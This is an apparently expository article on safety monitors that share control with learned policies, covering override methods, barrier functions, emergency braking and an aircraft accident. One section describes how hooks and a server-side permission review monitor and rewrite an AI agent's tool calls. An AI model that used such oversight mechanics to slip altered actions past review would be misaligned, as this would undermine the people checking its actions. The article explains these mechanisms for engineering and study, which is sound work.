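# Partial overrides: dividing control between a safety monitor and a learned policy

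## How a safety monitor and a learned policy share control

A safety monitor checks another controller's commands and can change them before the machine carries them out. Engineers pair such monitors with learned policies, which are controllers, usually neural networks, that get their behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. A learned policy often handles a task better than hand-written rules do, but nobody can establish by inspecting it that it will never do anything dangerous. The monitor is therefore responsible for safety while the policy carries out the task. Control theorists call this arrangement a safety filter, formal verification researchers call it a shield, and aerospace engineers call it run time assurance.

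Waymo's self-driving cars have a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer serves as a "hard backstop" when a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is itself AI-based, so a monitor need not be a simple program. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a conventional safety system runs in parallel with Nvidia's end-to-end learned system. Both accounts come from the companies that build the systems.

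For example, a simple car could have a learned policy that sets the steering and acceleration, and a monitor that can apply the brakes.

### State, action, policy and reward

The state, s, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses five numbers for a small car on a race track: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. A car in traffic needs more, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead.

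The action a is also a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each thing the controller can set. Here a = (steering angle, acceleration), and each entry is called an action dimension. Suppose the acceleration can range from −8 m/s² (full braking) to +3 m/s².

The policy π maps what the car observes of the state to an action, a = π(s). Many policies give a probability for each possible action and draw one at random, which helps during training because it varies the actions tried.

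In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a reward, a single number that the designer might set higher for progress along the route and lower for a jerky ride. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is usually a little below 1.

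That training procedure does not guarantee safety. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* that a policy may try any behaviour during training, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a factory floor. The policy may still be unsafe after training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can leave something important out of the reward, and that even with the right reward, a trained policy may do badly in states unlike those it trained on.

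### Why a safe action needs a safe continuation

An action is safe only if it causes no accident now and leaves the car able to avoid one afterwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with the wheels straight and a new action every tenth of a second. At full braking it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The obstacle is 26 metres away, and the policy proposes to hold the speed. A tenth of a second later, the car has hit nothing, but it is 24 metres from the obstacle and can no longer brake in time to avoid a crash.

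An action that appears to violate no constraint can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

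The formal definition therefore starts from states. Some states satisfy every constraint at the present moment: the car is on the road and touching nothing. Within these lies a smaller safe set S, with the property that from every state in S at least one action leads to another state in S. Since the same holds at the next state, and the one after, the car can stay in S indefinitely. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the car carries out action a in state s, then the safe action set is

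A(s) = { a : f(s, a) ∈ S }.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in terms of what can follow an action. An action belongs to the set if some policy, applied from the next step onwards, satisfies the constraints at all later times. This need not be the learned policy, but the definition assumes that something will carry out the safe continuation if the learned policy does not.

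The car 26 metres from the obstacle can still stop in time if it brakes at about 4 m/s² or harder during this step and then brakes fully. With the wheels straight, the safe accelerations therefore run from −8 to about −4 m/s². Ten metres further back, every acceleration the car can produce would have been safe. The set of safe actions changes with the car's state, and speed matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues computed the largest safe set for their race-track car, the set shrank away from the edges of the track as the speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

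For most machines, nobody can compute the safe action set exactly, so monitors use a smaller set of actions that they can verify as safe. Krasowski and colleagues require that the test never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones. This guarantee depends on a model that covers everything the car and its surroundings might do. Guaranteeing safety is hard in traffic because another driver can always swerve into a stationary car, so designers often settle for "legal" safety, which excludes collisions that others make inevitable.

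### One control step

The sensors supply the state s, and the policy computes a proposed action a = π(s). The monitor then tests whether a is in the safe action set. If it is, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor replaces it with another action. The monitor's output is the executed action u, and only u reaches the steering and the brakes. The car moves to the state f(s, u), and the cycle begins again a tenth of a second later.

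A monitor has only a fraction of a second to test whether the machine can stay safe indefinitely. It can rely on a function computed beforehand, whose sign distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones, or it can simulate what happens next. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several monitors that simulate, all of which rely on a fallback controller that the designer trusts to bring the machine to safety and hold it there. In model predictive shielding, the monitor simulates the policy for one control interval and the fallback from then on. It accepts the policy's proposed action if the simulated machine breaks no constraint and ends somewhere the fallback can keep it indefinitely. For the car, the monitor simulates a tenth of a second of the proposed action, followed by full braking, and checks that the car stops short of the obstacle.

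The simulation tests whether the fallback would succeed, not whether the policy would have stayed safe by itself, a drawback that Kim and colleagues examine in detail. A policy that is about to steer around the obstacle fails the test because full braking one step from now would not stop the car in time. A related method, gatekeeper, simulates running the policy for longer before switching to the fallback, and looks for the latest switch that still works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it can do so in other states too.

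### Four ways to intervene

Suppose that, 26 metres from the obstacle, the policy proposes to go straight and brake gently, a = (0, −1). This action is outside the safe action set, and there are four standard responses in the literature.

**Replacement** discards the proposal and executes the fallback's action b(s):

u = a if a ∈ A(s), otherwise u = b(s).

The Simplex design uses a simple controller to back up a complex one. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed it under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity", and Sha (2008) explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one. The programmer can run the fast one, without letting it alter the items themselves, and use the slow one if the list comes out unsorted or time runs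 out. The result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains. A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only that the simple controller could still recover from the state that follows the command. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle.

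Replacement is crude because it treats a slightly wrong proposal the same as a wildly wrong one. Wang and colleagues add that the machine can chatter, jerking back and forth between the two controllers, when the policy keeps heading for the boundary.

**Projection** executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one:

u = the â in A(s) that minimises ‖â − a‖².

Here the car brakes at about −4 m/s², just enough. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe action set is convex, with no dents or holes, so there is exactly one nearest safe action. When actions have several dimensions, which action is nearest also depends on how many degrees of steering the designer counts as equal to 1 m/s² of braking. This choice affects which dimension is corrected most.

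**Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses:

u = a, with a drawn from π(· | s) restricted to A(s).

The policy can then pick any braking between −8 and −4 m/s², and the monitor doesn't need to correct its choice. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast this arrangement, in which the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, with one in which the shield corrects the learner's choice afterwards. Masking is simple if the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, because it only involves setting the probability of the forbidden ones to zero and scaling up the rest. For continuous actions, the monitor needs a description of the whole safe set at every step, which is more than the other methods require. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's full range of actions onto the safe range, but their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre,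 and the ranges in the braking example have different centres.

**Blending** executes a weighted average of the proposal and the fallback's action:

u = (1 − λ)a + λb(s), with λ between 0 and 1.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, increase the fallback's weight λ with the estimated risk, so that control passes gradually from the policy to the fallback. This is meant to avoid the sudden jumps of a hard switch, which also disturb training. But averaging an unsafe action with a safe one can produce a safe or an unsafe action, depending on λ. The car stops in time when λ = 0.5, which gives an acceleration of −4.5 m/s², but not when λ = 0.25, which gives −2.75 m/s². Cao and colleagues derive λ from a limit on the probability that the blended action is unsafe, which is a weaker guarantee than requiring the action to be in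 the safe action set.

### The control barrier function condition

Projection needs the safe action set in a form that a computer can search many times a second. The most common way to provide one is a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h(s) that measures the safety margin: positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The condition on the action is

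ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where ḣ(s, a) is the rate at which the margin changes under action a, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance a constant times h. In plain words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. The function h counts as a control barrier function if every state in the safe set offers at least one available action that meets the condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the main theorem: under mild smoothness assumptions, a controller that always satisfies the condition never leaves the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside, the same condition drives it back.

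Ames and colleagues use the margin h = D − τv for a car following another, where D is the gap, v the follower's speed and τ the minimum time gap in seconds. With τ = 2, a follower at 20 m/s, a leader at a steady 18 m/s, and α(h) = 0.5h, the margin at a gap of 45 metres is 5, and the condition allows any acceleration up to 0.25 m/s². At 40 metres the margin is zero, and the car must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. In many vehicle models the action enters the equations linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality in the action. Finding the nearest action that satisfies it is a standard problem that software can solve in real time.

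Finding h is the difficult part. If a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead of the same car, the margin is again zero, but the condition now requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. So D − τv is not a valid barrier function for that situation, even though the car could stop in 25 metres. Ames and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to define h(s) as the smallest margin that occurs during a known evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Barrier functions built in different ways give different safe sets, and Wang and colleagues observe that these are often smaller than the largest possible one.

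### A monitor that controls only the brake

All four interventions test the safety of the whole action, steering and acceleration together, but the monitor in this car controls only the brake. Suppose that the policy, 26 metres from the obstacle, proposes a = (10° left, −1), which steers ten degrees to the left and brakes gently. The monitor simulates full braking, rejects the proposal and sets the acceleration to −8 m/s², but leaves the steering unchanged. The car now executes (10° left, −8), an action that neither controller selected. The policy selected its steering angle for light braking, and the trusted fallback was full braking with the wheels straight. Is the combined action still in the safe action set, and what would the designer have to know about the car to be sure of that in advance?

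## What counts as a partial override

The car with the monitored brake executed (10° left, −8), taking its steering angle from the policy and its acceleration from the monitor. To define such actions in general, write the proposed action as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one entry for each action dimension, and the monitor's values as b = (b₁, …, bₙ). Let I be the set of dimensions that the monitor replaces. The executed action is

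uᵢ = bᵢ if i is in I, otherwise uᵢ = aᵢ.

If I is empty, the monitor has not intervened. The intervention is a whole override if I contains every dimension and a partial override if it contains only some. The dimensions outside I are the kept dimensions, and u is the combined action. In the car, I contains only the acceleration, so the monitor needs no value for the steering. The monitor's values may depend on the policy's proposal as well as on the state. For example, the monitor could brake harder when the policy steers towards the obstacle than when it steers away. The definition does not require the combined action to be safe.

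In a partial override, a kept dimension has whatever value the policy proposed. If a monitor that controls every dimension replaces (10°, −1) with its own swerve, which happens to be (10°, −8), the executed action is the same as in the partial override. But if the policy had proposed 12°, the partial override would have executed 12° and the whole override 10°. A single pair of proposed and executed actions is therefore not always enough to tell which kind of override took place.

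### Fixed and state-dependent splits

In the simplest design, the set I of overridden action components is the same at every intervention. For example, a monitor that controls only the brakes either replaces the acceleration or does nothing, so the designer knows in advance that the policy will always steer.

In other designs, I depends on the state and the proposal. A monitor for a robot arm could stop whichever joints are close to the end of their range and let the others follow the policy. This is more flexible, but the monitor must be able to command every joint and needs a rule for choosing which to override. An arm with seven joints has 2⁷ − 2 = 126 possible partial overrides, each of which leaves the policy in control of a different set of joints. A designer who wants a guarantee has to cover every one that can occur, rather than the single partial override of a fixed split.

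Cao and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that measures risk, a fallback, and an intervention rule that determines when and how the fallback takes effect. They observe that researchers have given the intervention rule much less attention than the other two parts. Choosing I is part of the intervention rule.

### A projection with numbers

Projection is easy to confuse with a partial override because it also changes the policy's action as little as possible. Suppose an obstacle juts into the lane from the right, so steering left and braking both help. The policy proposes a = (2° left, −1).

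Where the safety condition is linear in the action, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, write the safe actions as those with w · a ≥ c, where the vector w and the number c change with the state. For easy arithmetic, take w = (1, −2) and c = 10, so the condition is

a₁ − 2a₂ ≥ 10.

The proposal scores 2 + 2 = 4, which is 6 short. The nearest safe action lies in the direction of w:

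u = a + ((c − w · a) / ‖w‖²) w = (2, −1) + (6/5)(1, −2) = (3.2, −3.4).

The projection changes both dimensions. The projected action brakes harder and turns the wheel 1.2° further than the policy's action. With a single constraint of this kind, each dimension changes in proportion to its entry in w, so it stays the same only if that entry is zero. If the constraint were a₂ ≤ −4, without a steering term, the projection would give (2, −4) and leave the steering unchanged.

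Overriding only the acceleration can also satisfy the original condition. If the steering stays at 2°, the car has to brake at 4 m/s², which again gives (2, −4). This action changes only one control, but it is further from the proposal than the projection is, at a distance of 3 instead of about 2.7. Cao and colleagues design their filter around "minimal intervention", by which they mean leaving the learned policy as much control as possible. That could mean the monitor should make the smallest total change or change the fewest controls.

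Whether projection gives a partial override depends partly on how the designer measures distance. Krasowski and colleagues define projection for any distance function, and one option is the sum of the absolute changes. By that measure, the projection above is a distance of 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 from the original action and the partial override is a distance of 3, so the partial override is the nearest safe action.

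### Seven interventions on one proposal

The table applies seven interventions to the same proposal, (2°, −1). The fallback is full braking with the wheels straight, (0°, −8).

| Intervention | Executed action | What happens to the policy's steering |
|---|---|---|
| Partial override of the acceleration | (2°, −8) | Kept |
| Whole replacement | (0°, −8) | Discarded |
| Projection | (3.2°, −3.4) | Shifted by 1.2° |
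| Blending with λ = 0.5 | (1°, −4.5) | Averaged with the fallback's |
| Masking | Any action that meets the condition | The policy chooses it from the safe actions |
| Rate limit of 1° per step, starting from straight wheels | (1°, −1) | Cut to 1° |
| Handover | (2°, −1) before the switch, (0°, −8) after it | Kept, then discarded |

Projection and blending usually change every dimension of the proposed action, so by the definition they are whole overrides, even when the changes are tiny. The same is true of filters that add a learned correction to the action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains such a filter for a robot hand and compares it with a filter that switches to the fallback and another that executes the closest acceptable action. All three filters work on the hand's action as a whole.

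In a partial override, the monitor and the policy control different dimensions of the action at the same time, whereas in a handover they have control at different times. Masking doesn't override anything, because the policy only proposes safe actions.

### Borderline cases

The rate limit in the table changes the steering and leaves the acceleration as proposed, so it fits the definition of a partial override. Separate limits on each dimension often have this effect, because an action can exceed one limit and not another. A limit on the overall size of the action instead scales down every dimension together. A limit that applies regardless of danger, such as one that never lets the steering turn faster than 1° per step, is better treated as a property of the car than as a monitor's intervention.

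A weighted projection is harder to classify. If the designer weights a change in steering a hundred times as heavily as a change in acceleration, by minimising 100(u₁ − a₁)² + (u₂ − a₂)², the projection gives about (2.015°, −3.99). No passenger could distinguish this from the partial override (2°, −4). The two methods differ noticeably when braking alone cannot satisfy the condition. If the condition were a₁ − 2a₂ ≥ 20, keeping the steering at 2° would require braking at 9 m/s², and the car can manage only 8. The weighted projection would then change the steering as well and execute (4°, −8). A monitor that controls only the brakes could not do this, so a heavy weight on changing a dimension is not equivalent to a rule against changing it.

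The hardest case is when the coordinates used to describe an action determine whether an override is partial. Consider a delivery robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels separately. Its policy could output the total torque, which drives the robot forward, and the difference between right and left, which turns it. Suppose the policy proposes a total of 10 newton-metres and a difference of 2, so the right wheel gets 6 and the left wheel 4. The monitor changes the total to −10 and keeps the difference, so the right wheel now gets −4 and the left wheel −6. This is a partial override if the action is described by total and difference, but a whole one if it is described by wheel torques, because both wheel torques have changed.

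The opposite happens if the monitor can control only the left wheel. Changing that wheel from 4 to −6 while the right wheel stays at 6 lowers the total from 10 to 0 and raises the difference from 2 to 12. The robot stops driving forward and turns left in place.

Let M be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each replaced dimension and a 0 for each kept one, so that u = a + M(b − a). In new coordinates z = Ca, M becomes CMC⁻¹, which is usually not diagonal, so the part the monitor controls no longer corresponds to a set of individual dimensions. The rank doesn't change, so the monitor controls one independent direction out of two in both descriptions of the robot. "Partial override" therefore has a definite meaning only once the designer has specified the coordinates, and the natural choice is the coordinates in which the policy issues its action.

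### Automatic emergency braking

Millions of drivers already share control this way with automatic emergency braking, where the driver takes the policy's place and the braking system is the monitor. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers these systems in passenger cars and light vans, requires them to command at least 5 m/s² of deceleration from the brakes when they detect an imminent collision. The system sends no command to the steering, so I is fixed and steering is a kept dimension. The driver can cancel the braking, for example by steering or by flooring the accelerator.

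The trigger is much cruder than a test for the safe action set. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) explains that the systems of the time braked when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell to about one or two seconds. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s. With a two-second threshold, the system would not brake until the gap was two centimetres, even though the car behind could not avoid a crash if the one in front braked suddenly.

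The rules also allow some crashes despite braking. Under the regulation's original text, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h on a dry road must avoid it, but one approaching at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. The deadline is September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a government freeze have made it uncertain when and in what form the standard will take effect.

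### Rewriting one field of a tool call

Partial overrides also occur in software. An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which means naming a tool and filling in its fields. Each field is an action dimension, although its value is often text instead of a number. For instance, the tool that Anthropic's agent Claude uses to write a file has one field for the file's location and one for its content.

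Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes how developers can attach their own functions, called hooks, that run before a tool call takes effect. In one example, a hook intercepts each call to write a file and adds the name of a sandbox, a directory set apart from the rest of the system, to the start of the file's path. The hook replaces one dimension of the call, the path, and keeps the content unchanged.

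Projection is difficult for text fields. Krasowski and colleagues point out that discrete actions may have no suitable measure of distance, and it is hard to say which permitted file location is "nearest" to a forbidden one. Using a rule to replace the field avoids this problem.

According to Anthropic's reference documentation, the hook's output replaces the entire set of fields, so the override is partial only if the hook's code copies across every field that should stay the same.

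The documentation also covers the case where another check has already run. In auto mode, a server reviews calls so that the user need not approve each one, but it reviews the call Claude wrote, not the version the hook returned. If the hook changes a field without making its own permission decision, the agent software can deny the altered call. Claude can then issue the altered call itself for the server to review. If Claude repeats it exactly, the software ignores any further rewriting by the hook, so the call that runs is the one the server reviewed. This precaution makes sense because the altered call combines Claude's choices with the hook's, which makes it a new action that approval of the original does not cover.

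Many monitors for agents never rewrite a field. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for safety rules that can require the user to confirm an action or make the agent re-examine it, among other responses. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that existing policy engines are too limited because they can only allow or deny a request. Tallam proposes six more responses, one of which modifies the call's arguments.

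### Reasons for overriding only in part

One reason to use a partial override is to disturb the task less. A driver whose car brakes by itself can still steer around the obstacle, and a robot arm whose monitor leaves the gripper alone does not drop what it is holding. But a change to a single dimension can still be violent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that sudden hard braking may cause a rear-end crash. They propose braking earlier and more gently, which is still a partial override, so the problem is when and how hard the car brakes.

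Staying close to the policy's proposed action does not necessarily improve task performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared whole replacement, projection and masking on two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and whole replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks on an agent's tool calls can raise its success rate by preventing silent errors that would make the task unrecoverable. Neither work tested partial overrides against whole ones, so both provide indirect evidence against assuming that a smaller intervention is better.

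A partial override can also make the monitor simpler. Computing a projection takes longer as the number of dimensions grows, and *FAITH* (2026) gives this as a reason to train a neural network to make the correction instead. That network still corrects the whole action, and learning errors mean it meets its safety condition only approximately. A monitor that only brakes can use a short formula that works with any driver or driving policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe following distance by a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind may accelerate during its response time before braking. For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking at 8 m/s² in front and 5 m/s² behind, the safe distance is about 32 metres.

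The objection is that the calculation is simple because it makes an assumption about the dimensions the policy still controls. It leaves out the steering angle because the definition covers two cars on a straight road with no sideways manoeuvres. If the policy changes lanes into a small gap, the formula no longer applies. A monitor can ignore a dimension in its calculations only if somebody has shown that it does not matter, or has restricted what the policy may do with it.

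A monitor often leaves the steering to the policy because it lacks the equipment to take over. It may have no connection to the steering, or no sensors that show whether the next lane is free. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, writing for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore planned their system in two stages. The first uses existing forward-facing sensors and prevents only front-to-rear crashes. The second also guards against reckless cut-ins and unsafe merging, but needs a detailed map and cameras all around the car, which they estimated would cost five to ten times as much as an existing emergency braking system. For a designer with a limited budget, controlling only the brakes may be much better than controlling nothing. They cite a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes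 with injuries. But the monitor's lack of equipment does not make the policy's steering any safer.

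## Why safe parts can combine into an unsafe action

A partial override can produce an unsafe action even when the policy's proposal and the monitor's fallback are both safe. Suppose a car on a motorway is doing 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 20 m/s. Another car is approaching in the overtaking lane at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind the first car. The first car can pull out, which takes two seconds, or stay in its lane. It can also accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 4 m/s². For simplicity, each action lasts a few seconds and the other two drivers hold their speeds.

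| | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pull out | Safe: the faster car gains only about 6 metres before the speeds match | Unsafe: after two seconds the faster car is 12 metres behind and closing at 13 m/s |
| Stay in lane | Unsafe: the car hits the lorry after about 3.5 seconds | Safe: the car slows to the lorry's speed after gaining about 3 metres on it |

The policy proposes to pull out and accelerate. The monitor, which controls only the brakes, detects the shrinking gap to the lorry and brakes as if the car were staying in its lane. But the policy still controls the steering, so the car pulls out and slows down in front of faster traffic. Accelerating while pulling out would have been safe, and so would braking in the lane, but braking while pulling out causes a crash.

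### When mixing is harmless

Mixing safe actions would never cause trouble if the safe action set were a product, meaning that each dimension had its own set of permitted values and every combination of permitted values was safe:

A(s) = A₁(s) × A₂(s) × … × Aₙ(s).

If an action has two dimensions, such as steering and braking, and each is separately limited to a range without gaps, the permitted actions form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

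The converse also holds. If every mixture of two safe actions is safe, then any steering angle from one safe action can be safely combined with any acceleration from another, so the safe action set is a product. With more dimensions, the same argument works one dimension at a time. So whenever the safe action set is not a product, there are two safe actions that combine into an unsafe one.

Most safe action sets are not products, because the dimensions affect each other. One dimension can make up for another, as in the condition a₁ − 2a₂ ≥ 10 for the obstacle jutting into the lane. Here a₁ is the steering to the left in degrees and a₂ is the acceleration in m/s². Steering 10° without braking meets the condition exactly, and so does braking at 5 m/s² with the wheels straight. If the car combines the steering from the second action with the acceleration from the first, it neither steers nor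 brakes, which violates the condition. A linear condition gives a product only if it involves a single dimension.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that for continuous actions, the set of safe actions is often non-convex, with dents or separate pieces. A monitor that checks each dimension separately treats this set as a box. Usually no box includes every safe action and excludes every unsafe one, so the monitor has to allow some unsafe actions, block some safe ones, or both.

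### Steering and braking share the same grip

Dimensions can also compete for something limited. A car's tyres have a certain amount of grip, and hard braking leaves less of it for turning. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead, and has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. The tyres can supply a total acceleration of 0.9 g, where g is 9.81 m/s², so

(sideways acceleration)² + (braking)² ≤ (0.9 g)².

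If the sideways acceleration p is constant, moving 2 metres sideways takes t = √(4/p) seconds. With braking q, the car covers 25t − ½qt² metres in that time. The policy proposes a swerve of 0.7 g with braking of 0.2 g, which is well within the limit. The table shows what happens if the monitor keeps the swerve and raises the braking.

| Braking | Sideways acceleration available for the swerve | Time to move 2 m sideways | Distance covered |
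|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g (as proposed) | 0.70 g | 0.76 s | 18.5 m |
| 0.56 g | 0.70 g | 0.76 s | 17.5 m |
| 0.8 g | 0.41 g | 0.99 s | 21.0 m |

Braking at 0.8 g leaves only √(0.9² − 0.8²) ≈ 0.41 g for steering. When the car reaches the obstacle, it has moved about 1.8 metres sideways instead of 2, and it clips the corner at more than 60 km/h. But raising the braking to 0.56 g improves on the policy's proposal, because the tyres can still deliver the whole swerve and the car travels a shorter distance during it. Partial overrides of the same dimension can therefore help or harm, depending on their size.

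The monitor's choice of 0.8 g makes sense if its calculation includes only braking. Even at 0.9 g, the car would need about 35 metres to stop, so braking alone could not prevent a crash, but braking hard would make it less severe. The policy could have avoided the crash altogether, but the monitor's braking made that impossible.

This calculation treats the car as a point. It assumes that sideways acceleration begins instantly, grip is equal in all directions, and the car doesn't need to straighten up afterwards. A real car takes time to start turning, and it covers the policy's 1.5-metre margin in only about 0.06 seconds, so the real swerve might fail even without the monitor. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) has a more realistic model, in which the driver turns the wheel at a limited rate and the grip limit is an ellipse instead of a circle.

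The most important assumption is that the brakes get their full 0.8 g and the steering gets what is left. The two controllers together demand 1.06 g, which is more than the tyres can supply. If the car instead reduced both demands in proportion, it would swerve at 0.59 g, brake at 0.68 g and clear the obstacle in about 18.5 metres. The outcome therefore depends on how the car's hardware handles demands the tyres cannot meet, which neither the policy nor the monitor controls.

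*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) notes that above a certain speed, and with less than about two seconds to a collision, steering can avoid more crashes than braking. The car in the example has 0.8 seconds. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a driver can start to swerve later than they could start to brake and still avoid a crash, and can wait longest if they do both at once. So the system should allow braking during a swerve, but choose the braking and steering together.

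Overriding one dimension can change the physical effect of another. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports tests in which a car avoided an obstacle by steering, by braking its wheels unequally, or by both. Combining them gave the greatest sideways capability, but in that car, unequal braking of the front wheels turned the steering wheel towards the less heavily braked side, which worked against the swerve. A monitor that uses the brakes this way may therefore move the steering without sending it a command.

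### Why averaging is a different problem

Blending can also turn two safe inputs into an unsafe action, but for a different reason. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, considers a robot that follows a weighted average of a human operator's commands and those of an automatic planner. The operator chooses a safe route on one side of some obstacles, and the planner selects a safe route on the other. If the two have similar weights, the robot goes between the routes and can hit an obstacle. Giving the planner much more weight overrules the operator's safe choice, and giving the operator much more weight means that the planner provides no help.

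Trautman proves that averaging is in general suboptimal whenever the operator or the planner has more than one plausible route. Optimality here covers safety, efficiency and agreement between the two, so a suboptimal average doesn't necessarily cause a collision. Trautman ran no experiments, but in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020) tested averaging in a simulated disaster site. They gave the operator and an obstacle-avoidance program equal weight in both forward speed and turning speed, and the robot was safer and faster than when the operator drove it without help. Averaging can therefore work well in practice, although this experiment didn't compare it with a method that chooses between routes.

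Averaging two safe actions is always safe if the set of safe actions is convex, because a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Replacing some dimensions of one safe action with those of another is always safe if the set is a product, meaning that the safe values of each dimension don't depend on the others. A set can have either property without the other. The actions within the grip limit form a disk, which is convex but not a product. A 0.7 g swerve with 0.2 g of braking is within the limit, and so is straight braking at 0.8 g. Their average needs only about 0.6 g, but combining the 0.7 g swerve with the 0.8 g braking needs 1.06 g, which exceeds the limit.

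Partial overrides can be safe where blending, which averages two actions, is not. Suppose a robot can safely pass a pillar on the left or the right at any speed up to 1 m/s. Combining the steering of one safe action with the speed of another is still safe, but averaging a left turn and a right turn drives the robot into the pillar. Showing that one method is safe for a given machine therefore doesn't show that the other is.

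### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Its crew and its autopilots had moved two parts of the tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, in opposite directions. Both parts raise or lower the nose. The elevators are hinged surfaces that the pilots move with the control wheel, and the stabiliser in front of them tilts slowly to keep the aircraft balanced.

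According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. The lever switches the flight system to a mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its normal descent path. Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots (the commission could not establish which) engaged both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode.

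The captain still wanted to land and told the first officer to push the control wheel forward. The elevators moved further and further nose-down. Meanwhile the autopilots tilted the stabiliser from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, in about 18 seconds. The first officer seems to have tried to adjust the stabiliser with a switch on the control wheel, but the switch had no effect while an autopilot was engaged.

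At first the two movements cancelled out, and the aircraft flew level. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabiliser tilt has a much larger effect than a degree of elevator movement. The nose began to rise even though the first officer was still pushing.

The first officer disconnected the autopilots after about half a minute, but the stabiliser stayed at −12.3°. An automatic protection against stalling then increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the control wheel fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He then gave up the landing and applied more thrust. The nose rose to more than 52° above the horizontal, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

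In most of the earlier examples, a monitor overrides a policy. Here people overrode an automatic controller, but control was divided in the same way. The crew took over the elevators and left the stabiliser to the autopilots. Nose-down elevator was reasonable for returning to the descent path, and nose-up stabiliser was reasonable for a climb, but the combination suited neither manoeuvre.

The accident also shows that an unsafe combination can look harmless for a while. A check of the aircraft's path during the first few seconds would have found level flight. The danger was in the position of the stabiliser, which took away the crew's ability to lower the nose later. The definition of a safe action therefore requires a safe continuation, and the state has to include the machine's slow-moving parts.

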